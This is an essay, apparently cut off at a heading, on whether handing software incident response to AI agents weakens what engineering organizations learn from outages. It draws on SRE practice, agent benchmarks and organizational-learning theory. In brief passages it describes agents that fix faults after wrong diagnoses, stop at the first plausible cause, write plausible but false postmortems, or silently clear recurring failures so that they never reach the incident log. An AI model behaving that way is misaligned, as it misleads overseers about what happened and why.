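# Whether handing incidents to AI agents weakens what organizations learn from failures

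## What incident response teaches, and which parts agents now do

Incident response is the work of noticing that a software service has failed, restoring it, and finding out why it failed. An incident is an unplanned event that harms or threatens a service and calls for a prompt response, such as card payments failing at a shop or a database running out of space. Companies that run large services put engineers on call, taking turns to answer alerts at any hour. Many of these companies practise site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google more than twenty years ago.

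Companies now hand part of this work to AI agents, programs that use a large language model to query systems, run commands and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In an agent-handled incident, an AI agent does the diagnosis, the repair or the review, alone or with human approval. Agents may well restore service sooner. But Kalache (2026), drawing on experience as a reliability engineer at LinkedIn, argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that routine incidents are how responders safely develop an intuition for how their systems behave and fail. If so, a company could repair faster and still lose some of its organizational learning, meaning lasting change in what an organization knows or does that comes from experience and doesn't depend on one person.

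### One outage, from alert to follow-up

In an invented online shop, the checkout service queries a stock service to check whether each item is available, and the stock service looks up the answer in a database. At 02:40 an alert wakes the on-call engineer because one checkout in five is failing.

The on-call engineer first decides how serious the failures are. She checks how many customers they affect and whether the alarm could be wrong. Over many nights of doing this, she learns what normal traffic looks like and which alarms are worth getting up for. While she is checking, colleagues join the chat thread and ask what is going on. Instacart's *Blueberry*, an account of the grocery company's in-house on-call agent, identifies this early confusion as the hardest problem, because a team at that stage often needs a shared understanding more than a deep analysis of causes.

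She begins the diagnosis with a deployment from two o'clock that she suspects, reads it and rules it out. She then follows the runbook, a document of steps for diagnosing and repairing known problems, and adds database capacity, which is its step for a slow stock service. Nothing changes, so she wakes a colleague who knows the stock service, and he remembers that a nightly inventory job has been growing. Together they work out that the job slowed the database for a minute, checkout requests timed out, and every checkout server retried each failed request up to ten times. The retries kept the database overloaded long after the job had finished.

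Both engineers leave with a better mental model, a person's working understanding of how a system behaves and fails. She learned from the dead ends that extra capacity does not fix this kind of overload. Because they reasoned aloud together, some of what they learned also enters the team's shared mental model, the part of that understanding its members have in common.

At 03:25 they switch off the retries and checkouts succeed again. The time to mitigate, which is how long it takes to stop the harm, is 45 minutes. The time to resolve runs until the team closes the incident, perhaps two days later. Switching off the retries is a first-order fix: it restores service without changing the underlying conditions. The engineers learn from it which action works and what else that action affects.

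A first-order fix can also succeed without any understanding of the failure, so a recovered service is weak evidence that anyone understood what went wrong. Restarting every checkout server, for example, might have worked. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for operations agents, agents that had submitted a wrong diagnosis of a simulated failure still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the test conditions. Some agents corrected themselves after the wrong diagnosis, while others matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy.

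The postmortem, meaning both the written review of an incident and the discussion that produces it, should spread the understanding. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for reliability engineers, recommends that everyone who took part in the incident contribute, since a team writing alone easily overlooks causes, and that the company circulate the result as widely as it can. In the invented shop, the payments team reads the draft and finds the same retry setting in its own service. This prompts the team to check the service's history, where it finds an unnoticed near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a timely catch. Two weeks earlier, the service had started to overload and had recovered only because traffic was light.

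Follow-up work should then produce a second-order fix, which removes the conditions that caused the failure. The shop caps retries in every service, corrects the runbook and adds an alert on retry volume. It might also rehearse the outage with new staff, as Google does in its Wheel of Misfortune exercise, where engineers act out an old postmortem. All of this goes into organizational memory, which is the people, documents, routines and software where an organization keeps what it has learned.

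Google describes a case in which follow-up work after an outage helped years later. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers with an automated process that lists the active machines and erases their disks. Part of the process failed, so they ran it again. This time the list was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased every machine of that type worldwide. Engineers spent two days reinstalling the machines and several weeks auditing the automation and adding checks. Three years later, a similar incident did far less damage. Google credits the earlier follow-up work, whose checks worked without anyone on shift having to remember the first outage.

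### Skill, shared understanding, records

Three things came out of the shop's outage, and each could erode while the others held.

An individual's skill at diagnosis fades with disuse, which researchers call deskilling when the cause is a machine taking over the task. A team's shared mental model can decay even if every member stays competent, for instance because each engineer now works through incidents alone with an agent and nobody wakes the colleague who knows about the inventory job. Records and routines can also become outdated even if the people remain excellent. High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected, so they have to maintain all three with few accidents to learn from.

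Agents could easily leave a company with fuller records of its incidents but fewer people who can act on those records unaided. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, describe agents at Google that draft postmortems, write handover notes and revise runbooks based on how responders used them. Another system, AI Insights, extracts lessons from past incidents and supplies them to other agents. @Scale (2026), an engineering conference, published a procedure in June in which a human expert reviews each agent investigation and writes corrections into the agent's workflow. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, from the makers of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) coding tool Kiro, also counts it as an advantage that their agent writes down what it has learned.

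Whether that is a loss is disputed. In *AI in SRE*, a longer Google paper with the same short title, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially. They want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. But their agent hands an incident to a human when it cannot find the cause or when the case falls outside its safe boundaries, and those are the incidents where a person would most need manual skills.

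### Informing, acting after approval, acting alone

How much practice an engineer loses depends on what the agent does. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy. Software does the monitoring at every level, and the levels differ in who does the remaining work.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a recovery of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
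| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Software | Human | Software | Human |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L1 the agent only informs. The shop's engineer would wake to a message naming the retry loop, with links to the evidence, and would switch the retries off herself. At L2 the agent prepares the change and makes it only if she approves. From L3 upward it acts alone. An L3 agent may take set actions in well-defined situations, and she might not learn of them until morning. An L4 agent could add capacity, see no improvement, then try switching off the retries and keep watching until the service was stable.

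Google's agent, AI Operator, has run on thousands of incidents, working at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. If a control system detects increased risk during an incident, it demotes an L3 request to L2 and prompts a human for input.

L2 is the hardest level to interpret, because Google's scale uses it for both careful review and approval without reading. An approver may learn a good deal about the system by working through the agent's evidence, but learns next to nothing by approving a fix unread. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), an episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Nawaz Dhandala, whose company OneUptime sells such tools, describes an agent that investigates a failure and writes the code to fix it before paging an engineer to review and merge. The team behind it has 22 engineers, who ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it.

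### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

The boldest published claims are about Devin Oncall, which the AI company Cognition released on October 15, 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on SREGym. The benchmark plants a fault in a live test system, and an agent passes only if it identifies the cause and repairs the damage.

The 100% comes from Cognition's own evaluation on SREGym-Lite, a set of 17 faults; the full benchmark has 90 problems. A rival product, CloudThinker, also reached 100% on the small set. Clark and colleagues had tested earlier models on the full set, where agents succeeded end to end in 27% to 61% of runs. No agent identified both interacting causes in failures like the invented shop's, where a brief trigger starts a self-sustaining overload. Newer models are much stronger. On the small set, Claude Sonnet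 5 scored 45.1% at best, and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. But Rachleff and colleagues themselves say that real investigations are messier than the benchmark, and that agents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Their remedy is a second agent that challenges the first one's reasoning, which the engineer would otherwise have to do.

According to the same launch post, Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, without human help, but the post gives no severity for them. A co-founder of Reducto says its engineers mostly no longer get paged. Across all customers, Devin handles thousands of alerts a day. Other customers use it only to inform their engineers. At Modal, which rents out computing infrastructure, engineers take over after Devin's early investigations, and Cognition's *How Modal uses Devin to investigate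 80% of its incidents* counts the investigations that were useful. All these figures come from Cognition, which sells Devin.

So do the numbers in the trade press from re:Invent, the AWS conference that ran from November 30 to December 4. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird has launched an agent that acts as incident commander, coordinating the response and calling in humans when it needs their judgment. The article's figures, including customers with millions of alerts a day, come from NeuBird's president, and the outlet discloses that its video arm is a paid media partner of the event. The conference programme gives a more modest picture of current practice. *The re:Invent 2026 Attendee Guide* (Bhat, 2026) lists a workshop whose description says that most agents "stop at the root cause report", which is L1. The workshop teaches people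 to build agents that go further.

Surveys point the same way, though companies that sell operations software ran these too. PagerDuty (2026) surveyed 1,000 business leaders, IT leaders and developers and found that 59% of organizations were actively building AI into operational workflows. Dynatrace found that humans verify 69% of the decisions AI agents make and that 13% of organizations rely only on fully autonomous agents, but its questions also covered business applications, so the results are only a rough guide to incident work. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) points out that ordinary coding agents can already investigate a system that runs on Kubernetes, the common software for managing applications across many machines. Product adoption therefore understates use. AI labs also delegate this work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes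 the company's model as first responder to failures in building and deploying software.

Some practitioners would limit agents to providing information. In *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs favours read-only access during incidents because she thinks any power to change a system that is useful is probably also dangerous. Together, these sources suggest that agents that investigate incidents are common, while agents that act alone exist but mostly handle routine cases. None of the sources gives the share of all incidents that agents handle.

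### What erosion would look like

The testable question is whether an organization that hands incidents to agents becomes worse at explaining, repairing and preventing failures than it would have been if its engineers had kept the work. A fair test has to compare incidents of equal difficulty. Otherwise, average time to mitigate would fall if agents cleared the routine cases quickly, even if engineers were getting worse at understanding the rest. Engineers would also take longer per incident on the cases agents pass to them, with or without any loss of skill, because agents keep the easy ones.

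To test individual skill, a researcher could stage a fault and have engineers diagnose it without an agent. If skill is eroding, engineers whose agents have handled that sort of fault for a year will find the cause more slowly, or settle on a wrong one more often, than comparable engineers who kept doing the work by hand; otherwise, the two groups will perform about equally. To test the shared mental model, a researcher could ask each member of a team separately what would break if the stock database slowed down. Answers that diverge over time, or that agree but no longer match the system, would be signs of erosion. Answers that stay accurate and consistent across the team would be evidence against it.

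Records and routines leave traces in a company's files. Google treats repeated incidents and staff who avoid the postmortem process as signs of a failing culture, and asks teams with repeats whether their follow-up tasks take too long to close. If learning is eroding, there should be more repeats of failures that the company has already reviewed, and more incidents that end with a first-order fix and nothing after it. If learning is intact, repeats should stay level or fall relative to the amount of new code, and second-order fixes should still get finished. If lessons have moved from people into software, repeats could fall while performance in drills gets worse. Any count of repeats has to include the ones that agents repaired without paging anybody, because an agent that clears the same overload every night in thirty seconds can keep it out of the incident log for months.

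## Theories of how organizations learn from failure

A company can fix the same failure many times without asking whether its goals keep causing it. Organizational scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön based a theory of learning on the difference between correcting an error and questioning the goal behind it.

Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational Learning II*, start from an organization's theory-in-use, the strategies, assumptions and values that actually govern what its members do. An error is an outcome that differs from what people expected. In single-loop learning, people respond to an error by changing their strategies or assumptions but keep their values. In double-loop learning, they also change their values, and with them the standard of good performance. The distinction comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who used the example of a thermostat. Opening or closing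 a valve to keep a room at its set temperature corresponds to single-loop learning, and changing the setting to double-loop learning.

The invented shop's cap on retries was a second-order fix, but it was single-loop learning because the engineers still wanted every checkout to succeed. Double-loop learning would begin if somebody noticed that this goal was part of the problem. The servers retried so often because the shop did not want to lose a single order, and it lost far more orders to the resulting overload. The shop might then decide to turn some customers away during an overload so that the rest can pay, and its engineers would judge later outages by a different standard.

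Argyris and Schön give the example of a chemical firm whose managers set up a research division to produce growth. The division's inventions would have taken the firm into consumer products, with unfamiliar marketing and short product lives, but the managers also wanted predictable operations. Making the division more efficient would only have sharpened the conflict. Argyris and Schön do not count it as learning if one faction wins by rank or both settle for a stalemate. Double-loop learning requires people on each side to ask why they hold their positions, and the firm to build the answer into its plans and procedures. Otherwise the new understanding is lost when the few people who have it leave, which Argyris and Schön say often happens in software companies.

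Argyris and Schön do not assume that double-loop learning is an improvement, since an organization's new values may be worse than its old ones. People can also learn habits that block further learning, such as scapegoating or treating a critical issue as undiscussable. Geoffrey Vickers and other sceptics objected that only individuals learn. Argyris and Schön reply that a group can make collective decisions, authorize people to act for it and determine who belongs to it, so its members can inquire on its behalf. This answers the conceptual objection but doesn't show how often real organizations manage double-loop learning.

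### Wrong lessons from few events

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) give more weight to routines than to values, defining learning as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A runbook is one such routine. It gives engineers who were not there the lesson of an old outage but not the history behind it, so they can't easily tell whether the lesson was sound.

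Organizations learn well when they repeat a task many times and can measure the result. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that labour costs fell with each airframe built, roughly as

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, the cost falls by about a fifth each time the running total doubles. Major outages offer nothing like this. There are few of them, they differ from one another, and the system has usually changed since the last one.

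People with little evidence can link an outcome to the wrong action and still be sure they have learned something, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. Suppose a software team stops deploying code on Fridays and then has three months without incidents. Its engineers will probably credit the new rule, though traffic may simply have been light. Almost any routine looks successful in good times, so the organization commits to whatever it happened to adopt early. In very bad times, people keep switching routines because none of them works.

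An organization can also fall into a competency trap. People get decent results from an inferior procedure, so they use it more and improve at it, and they never gain enough experience with a better procedure to make switching worthwhile. For example, a team that can restart all its servers in two minutes has little reason to practise the slower work of finding out why they failed.

Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from because there are few cases, and arguments over responsibility and legal liability make those cases harder to interpret. One remedy Levitt and March describe is to write histories of events that might have happened. These are less politically charged than real disasters, though they may be wrong. Making changes more slowly can also help. A company that makes many small changes in quick succession alters the situation before anyone has understood it, and may drift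 at random instead of improving.

Forgetting is another problem. People most easily recall the routines they used recently or often, so old, unused skills become hard to retrieve, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described for operators of automated plants. Levitt and March also thought that retrieval could be too reliable. They expected the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied stored rules, to make learning harder because these systems left out the casual checking and accidental experiments that come with human searching. They based this argument on earlier theory and had no measurements to support it. They still thought that organizations learn from history despite these problems, and that this learning should be compared with other ways of making decisions, which also produce mistakes.

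### Near misses and the willingness to report them

Near misses can give organizations some of the experience that accidents are too rare to provide. The British psychologist James Reason explained why with his "Swiss cheese" model. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, pictures a system's defences as slices of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, the errors and violations of people working directly with the system, and these tend to close quickly. Others are latent conditions, which designers, builders, managers or maintainers leave behind and which can lie dormant for years.

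In a near miss, most of the holes line up, but something still stops the harm. An engineer who examined the near miss in the shop's payments service could have found the latent condition, its retry setting, two weeks before the outage and without any harm to customers. Without near-miss reports, people in a well-defended system presume that no accidents will happen because they haven't seen any.

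Reason's remedy is an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. This depends on a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. People who expect punishment will hold back, so a reporting culture depends on a just culture. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) defines a just culture as a shared understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy acts, so it still allows punishment. Commenting on guidance for airlines and other aviation organizations, Reason estimated that such organizations judge around 10% of contributing actions culpable, which in principle leaves people free to report the rest. He offered the figure as a general indication, not as the result of a study.

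Reason uses Chernobyl as his example of a system with no reporting. He quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer who said that for 35 years the country's nuclear stations did not tell one another about their accidents, so nobody could learn from them. Organizations can also have information about earlier events and still not learn from it. Marcus and Nichols (1999) point out in *On the edge* that plants in Ohio and Switzerland had been through the same sequence of events before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the operators had not learned from them.

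The number of reports is hard to interpret because it rises both when more goes wrong and when people report more honestly. *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of safety research in the Field Guide, cites Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors, which she attributed to openness.

A culture can also fail without any secrecy if it rewards the wrong thing. In the Royal Navy of the 1860s to 1880s, captains won promotion for gleaming ships. Their crews took watertight doors off the hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. More reports on how well the ships were polished would not have helped. The navy needed to question what it rewarded, which Argyris and Schön call double-loop learning.

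### What high-reliability organizations do

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study high-reliability organizations. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin founded this research, and that Karl Weick joined them soon afterwards. Their early work listed the conditions under which such organizations operate. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld studied what people in these organizations do from moment to moment. They named five processes that together produce "collective mindfulness", a detailed awareness of what is going on and the capacity to act on it.

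In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) illustrate their five principles with an organization that fell short of them. In May 2000, crews in New Mexico lit a fire at Cerro Grande to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. The fire escaped control, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

| Principle | What people have to do | What went wrong at Cerro Grande |
|---|---|---|
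| Preoccupation with failure | Report every lapse and near miss, and treat each as a possible symptom of a wider fault | The crew could not put out one edge of the first strip they burned, a sign of a more active fire than planned, and let it burn |
| Reluctance to simplify | Ask how a familiar-looking event differs from earlier ones, and listen to people who see it differently | The burn's leader rated its difficulty on the wrong scale, so it looked easier than it was |
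| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of the work at the front line, and speak up about anything odd | Dispatchers and the Park Service argued over when the rules allowed a fresh crew, and the fire grew |
| Commitment to resilience | Train broadly, rehearse worst cases, and keep the capacity to improvise | The remaining firefighters had worked for nearly thirty hours when relief came |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank | At 3 a.m. a dispatcher put off the leader's request for help until a supervisor arrived at 7 |

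Most people relax when they recognize a problem, but people in these organizations are supposed to worry that it resembles earlier ones only superficially. In 2003, NASA managers wrongly classed the debris that struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch as an almost familiar event. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail, according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*.

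Deference to expertise can also be dangerous. Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, took over at the Cerro Grande fire on the second morning. Weick and Sutcliffe suggest that others may then have watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would catch anything important.

### Perrow, Sagan and the problem of proof

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no amount of good practice will prevent disaster. Their interactions are complex, so faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and their parts are tightly coupled, so one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. The shop's retries are a small example of both. Reason accepts much of this, citing Perrow for the view that hardly any individual can understand such a system as a whole, and adds that layers of defence make it more opaque to the people who run it. If so, a company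 that adds a safeguard after every incident may also add complexity that contributes to the next one.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld reply to Perrow, in The Field Guide's summary, that mindful people can understand more of the complexity and loosen the coupling. The disagreement is about whether complexity and coupling are fixed properties of a technology. In software they often aren't, since an engineer can loosen the coupling between two services in an afternoon by capping retries. But repairing one interaction leaves the undiscovered ones in place, and the nuclear industry's record gives Perrow some support. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recounts that whenever that industry believed it could anticipate its problems, new ones appeared, such as stress corrosion cracking. It says the industry keeps learning, forgetting and relearning the need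 for resilience.

The political scientist Scott Sagan put more weight on motives. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, he argued that organizations protect their reputations, that the search for somebody to blame distorts accounts of what happened, and that secrecy keeps lessons from people who need them. The silence at Soviet nuclear stations fits his argument. So does Levitt and March's point about liability, which would affect a private company as much as an army. A just culture addresses part of this objection by protecting the engineer who reports an error, but it does less about managers whom the report would embarrass.

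High-reliability theory also has weak evidence that mindful practice causes safety. Weick and Sutcliffe attribute the success of high-reliability organizations to mindful practice, but they also write that outcomes are not their main interest. Researchers picked aircraft carriers and air traffic control largely for their good records, then described how people there worked. To show causation, they would need to compare these organizations with equally hazardous ones that had more accidents, which might hold the same briefings and rehearse the same worst cases. Money for training and spare staff could also explain both the practices and the safety.

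The Cerro Grande fire does not supply the missing evidence. Weick and Sutcliffe count wildland firefighting crews among high-reliability organizations, and such crews lit this fire. If a crew counts as a high-reliability organization until it fails, and the failure is then taken as proof that it was not mindful, no accident could contradict the theory. Weick and Sutcliffe also analysed the fire in hindsight. They concede that optimistic plans and thin staffing are common everywhere, and the official board of inquiry did not find the crew's judgments unreasonable given what the crew knew beforehand. A convincing case would have to show that burns with these faults escape more often than burns without them.

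A good safety record proves little when accidents are rare. If an organization has a major accident on average once every twenty years, at random, it has a 61% chance of getting through any given decade without one. An organization that is twice as safe has a 78% chance. Ten years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that an organization is the safer kind, so researchers need to compare many similar units and measure their practices before accidents happen. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) criticizes the advice itself, arguing that scholars have oversimplified the processes that stop their recommendations from working.

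### Software that engineers know only through screens

David Woods, Richard Cook and John Allspaw share Perrow's premise that nobody can understand a complex system completely. They conclude that people have to keep correcting their beliefs about the system, and that people find out what to correct through incidents. All three belong to a group of researchers and engineers who study how people keep online services running. The group's main statement, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), came out of a New York workshop where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University discussed three incidents.

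Their argument begins with the premise that nobody can see or touch running software. Engineers look at screens, type commands and infer the rest. The STELLA report calls the boundary between engineers and the software the line of representation, and Allspaw explains it step by step in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Human cognitive work happens above the line* (2019). Everything an engineer believes about the system below the line is therefore part of a mental model, and the system keeps changing after the engineer forms that model. Cook (2019) writes in *Above the Line, Below the Line* that no model will be both complete and up to date.

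One of the three incidents began when engineers tried to set up a single test server. They changed an installation script to fetch the newest version of Apache, the program that serves web pages. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes picked up the changed script and began to install the new version on several hundred live servers, where it would not start. The engineers had believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. The site barely stayed up, because the update process was broken on a few machines without anyone knowing, and those machines kept running the old version.

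An incident like this shows engineers where their mental models are wrong in a way that matters. They could hardly have found the fault by reading code, because each part worked as intended and the fault lay in how the parts interacted. SNAFUcatchers call such hidden faults "dark debt". Other people then correct their own models in the postmortem, and participants said these meetings repeatedly prompt the reaction "I didn't know that it worked that way".

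Postmortems can also fail in the way Sagan would predict. Companies often describe their reviews as blameless when they have only given up punishment and still attribute the failure to someone. They also become more willing to punish as losses grow. After an expensive outage, a review may become a "stage play", with vetted statements and forbidden topics, and staff who attend learn to avoid sensitive questions. Written postmortems then tend to go unread, and one participant called the library of past incidents a write-only memory. Cook doubts that such collections would be much use even if people read them, because systems change constantly and begin to fail in different places. If he is right, keeping better records cannot make up for engineers' outdated mental models.

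It is plausible that incidents correct engineers' mental models, and experienced engineers recognize the effect, but the workshop provides only thin evidence for it. The workshop was a way of drawing out expert knowledge and did not measure the effect. Each of the three companies chose its own incident, and the engineers had contained the trouble in all three. Nobody tested the engineers' mental models before and after, or compared them with those of colleagues who had not taken part.

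The argument also does not apply equally to all incidents. If people correct their mental models when something surprises them, a familiar alert with its usual cause will correct very little. Routine work may still prepare people for emergencies. SNAFUcatchers cite research suggesting that experts can be useful immediately in an emergency only if they have stayed in regular contact with the system. Experts who have not must work out what was happening before the failure and what others have already tried, and there may be no time for that in a fast-moving incident.

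## Arguments that agents weaken or strengthen learning

One worry is that experts can help immediately in an emergency only if they work with the system regularly, and an agent that handles routine incidents removes most of that contact. This worry is older than AI agents. Engineers have since added that nobody will think hard about postmortems, that teams will lose their shared understanding of their systems, and that people will get involved in a failure only after an agent has made it worse. Advocates of agents have replies to all of these worries, and they also argue that agents let a company learn from events that nobody used to have time to examine. Most of the arguments rest on analogy and experience, and several of the people making them work for companies that sell related products or services.

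### Lost practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because the system is behaving abnormally. But operators build and keep their skill through normal operation, which the machine now handles. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

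She also described how the skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, but one who is out of practice may make it swing, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Diagnosis also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an engineer whom an agent wakes at three in the morning has had no time to do this.

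Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could be true of on-call teams in 2026. Most of their experienced engineers learned to diagnose failures before agents did it for them, so if a team still takes over well from its agent, its performance may only reflect what its members learned earlier. Better technology has not solved the problem so far. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but Bainbridge's ironies remained.

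Kalache applies the argument to incidents and predicts that average resolution times will fall, while complex incidents will take much longer because responders have lost touch with their systems. He supports this with an example from aviation, where engine failures are so rare that a pilot may never experience one outside a simulator. American rules therefore require airline captains to complete training or a proficiency check every six months. He has no measurements from software teams. He recommends incident simulators as the remedy, and he works for Rootly, which sells an AI tool for incidents and has helped build such a simulator.

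Handing incidents to agents may harm new engineers' learning more than that of experienced engineers. *Looming Liability Machines (LLMs)*, a 2024 blog post, raised the concern that companies would stop hiring and training people to analyse failures once a language model could do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sees a similar risk to apprenticeship, because people in many fields become experts by repeating small tasks, which agents take first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that link sustained AI use to lost skills and reduced vigilance, and warns that some users may never acquire the skills.

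Papapanagiotou and colleagues oppose preserving manual repair skills at Google. They expect AI to multiply the amount of new code by four or more, which would overwhelm people working manually. They want engineers to set limits for agents and check the examples that Google uses to test those agents.

In Google's 2026 podcast episode *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the interviewer asked Zelesko, who leads the company's reliability engineers, about Bainbridge's problem of what happens when a machine hands control back to a person who has no experience. Zelesko answered that engineers should keep their knowledge of the infrastructure, though perhaps at a more abstract level, and that AI can teach them about it and store what they need. He also expects them to be on call much less.

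Bainbridge's paper contains an objection to this. If people acquire diagnostic knowledge only by using it, an agent that explains the architecture on request cannot replace practice. She also suspected that a display might present information so well that operators would not have to think about it and would learn less. Google's plan also depends on engineers' skill at investigating incidents, which it would allow to fade. Human experts verify the examples Google uses to test its agent, and the agent's reasoning follows examples of how people investigated earlier incidents. If engineers stop investigating, Google will have fewer new examples and fewer people able to tell a good investigation from a bad one. This is an inference from the design, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no data on engineers' skills.

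Google's position would be much stronger if agents rarely needed engineers to step in. Lost practice harms a company only when its agent fails on an incident that a practised engineer could have solved. If agents come to handle the hard cases better than practised engineers do, the loss will matter about as much as the loss of mental arithmetic after calculators. Agents have improved fast enough to make this possible. But a company that gives up practice now risks that they won't improve enough, and it would then need years to train engineers again.

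### Lost thinking

Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who used to work at Netflix, worries more about AI writing the postmortem than about AI making the repair. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, he notes that people often discover they don't understand something when they try to write it down. An engineer who writes a postmortem has to check whether the explanation fits the evidence. If a language model writes it, he argues, nobody has to make that check, and the result will still sound plausible to readers who don't know the details. The model may invent a dependency between two services or miss an interaction that mattered, and it will not talk to the people involved. Hochstein concludes that the company will learn much less, and some of what it learns may be false.

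He considers this more dangerous than letting AI write code or diagnose failures, because engineers test code and a diagnosis either helps to restore the service or doesn't, but a wrong report has no obvious test. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, since the SREGym results showed that an agent can restore a service after a wrong diagnosis. A wrong report can also be exposed later, if the failure returns after the company has finished the follow-up work. Both points make his worry more serious, because a wrong diagnosis that seemed to work could go straight into the postmortem, and months might pass before anything contradicted it.

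Hochstein doesn't object to AI gathering the material, which he considers drudgery. The software company incident.io makes a similar distinction in *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?* Its AI assembles a timeline from alerts, chat messages and code changes, and finds related past incidents. The company says people should then work out why the causes came together and which follow-up tasks matter. It also says the preparation often never happens because everyone is exhausted and has other work waiting. Without AI, then, many incidents would probably get no postmortem.

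Incident.io and Hochstein disagree about who should write the first draft of a postmortem. Incident.io's tool writes one so that nobody faces a blank page, while Hochstein wants people to do the writing. He argues that someone who uses AI to save effort is unlikely to put much effort into checking the result. Although incident.io sells the tool, it similarly warns that the most dangerous AI-assisted postmortem is one that sounds right though nobody did the thinking. A low error rate in AI-written summaries would reduce the risk of false lessons, but it would not show that the engineers had understood the failure.

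Engineers may also stop reading postmortems that AI writes. In *Synthesis is harder than analysis* and the posts published alongside it, Hochstein admits that his motivation to read a document drops to about zero when he suspects that AI wrote it. He calls this reaction irrational. If other engineers share it, they will learn less from AI-written postmortems, even accurate ones, though they often left human-written ones unread too.

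### Lost common ground

Responders need common ground, meaning a shared, up-to-date understanding of what is failing, which explanations are still open and who is checking each one. Hochstein argues in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026) that diagnostic tools do little to maintain common ground.

Hochstein's argument begins with how companies divide up their software. Each engineer understands one component and how it connects to its neighbours, so nobody has to understand the whole. This works until a failure arises from how several components interact, and responders have to piece together a picture of the whole from what each of them knows. They also need one another because a person working alone can fixate on a single explanation, a weakness Hochstein expects single agents always to share. Keeping the group aligned takes constant work because the facts keep changing. An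 agent can tell a newcomer what is going on, but its answer soon goes out of date. When Hochstein wrote the post in February 2026, he knew of no tool that would detect that a responder was struggling and step in.

Some learning happens in the same conversations. If an agent had identified the invented shop's retry loop at 02:41, the on-call engineer would have had no reason to wake her colleague, and neither would have learned what the other knew.

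Agent-written code has a similar effect. In Maestro's interview *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Kalache points out that responders used to look up who had written the broken code and ask that person for help. They can still find the name, but that person may have prompted an assistant to write the code and may not know how it works. This would reduce common ground even at a company where people handle every incident. Studies of agent-handled incidents therefore have to separate their effect from that of agent-written code, and many companies adopted both within a year or two.

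Hochstein's description is partly out of date now that there are products such as NeuBird's incident commander and Cognition's second agent, which challenges the first. His doubts about AI and complex failures also rest on the weak inference that agents will struggle because the best people do. People struggle partly because each of them knows only part of the system and has to explain it to the others under pressure. An agent with access to every service's code and logs has less need for those explanations.

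But this reply is about repairing the service. If an agent combines the fragments itself, its summary may be the only thing the engineers share afterwards. A company could get better at coordinating incidents while its engineers' understanding of the system diverged.

### Joining a failure late

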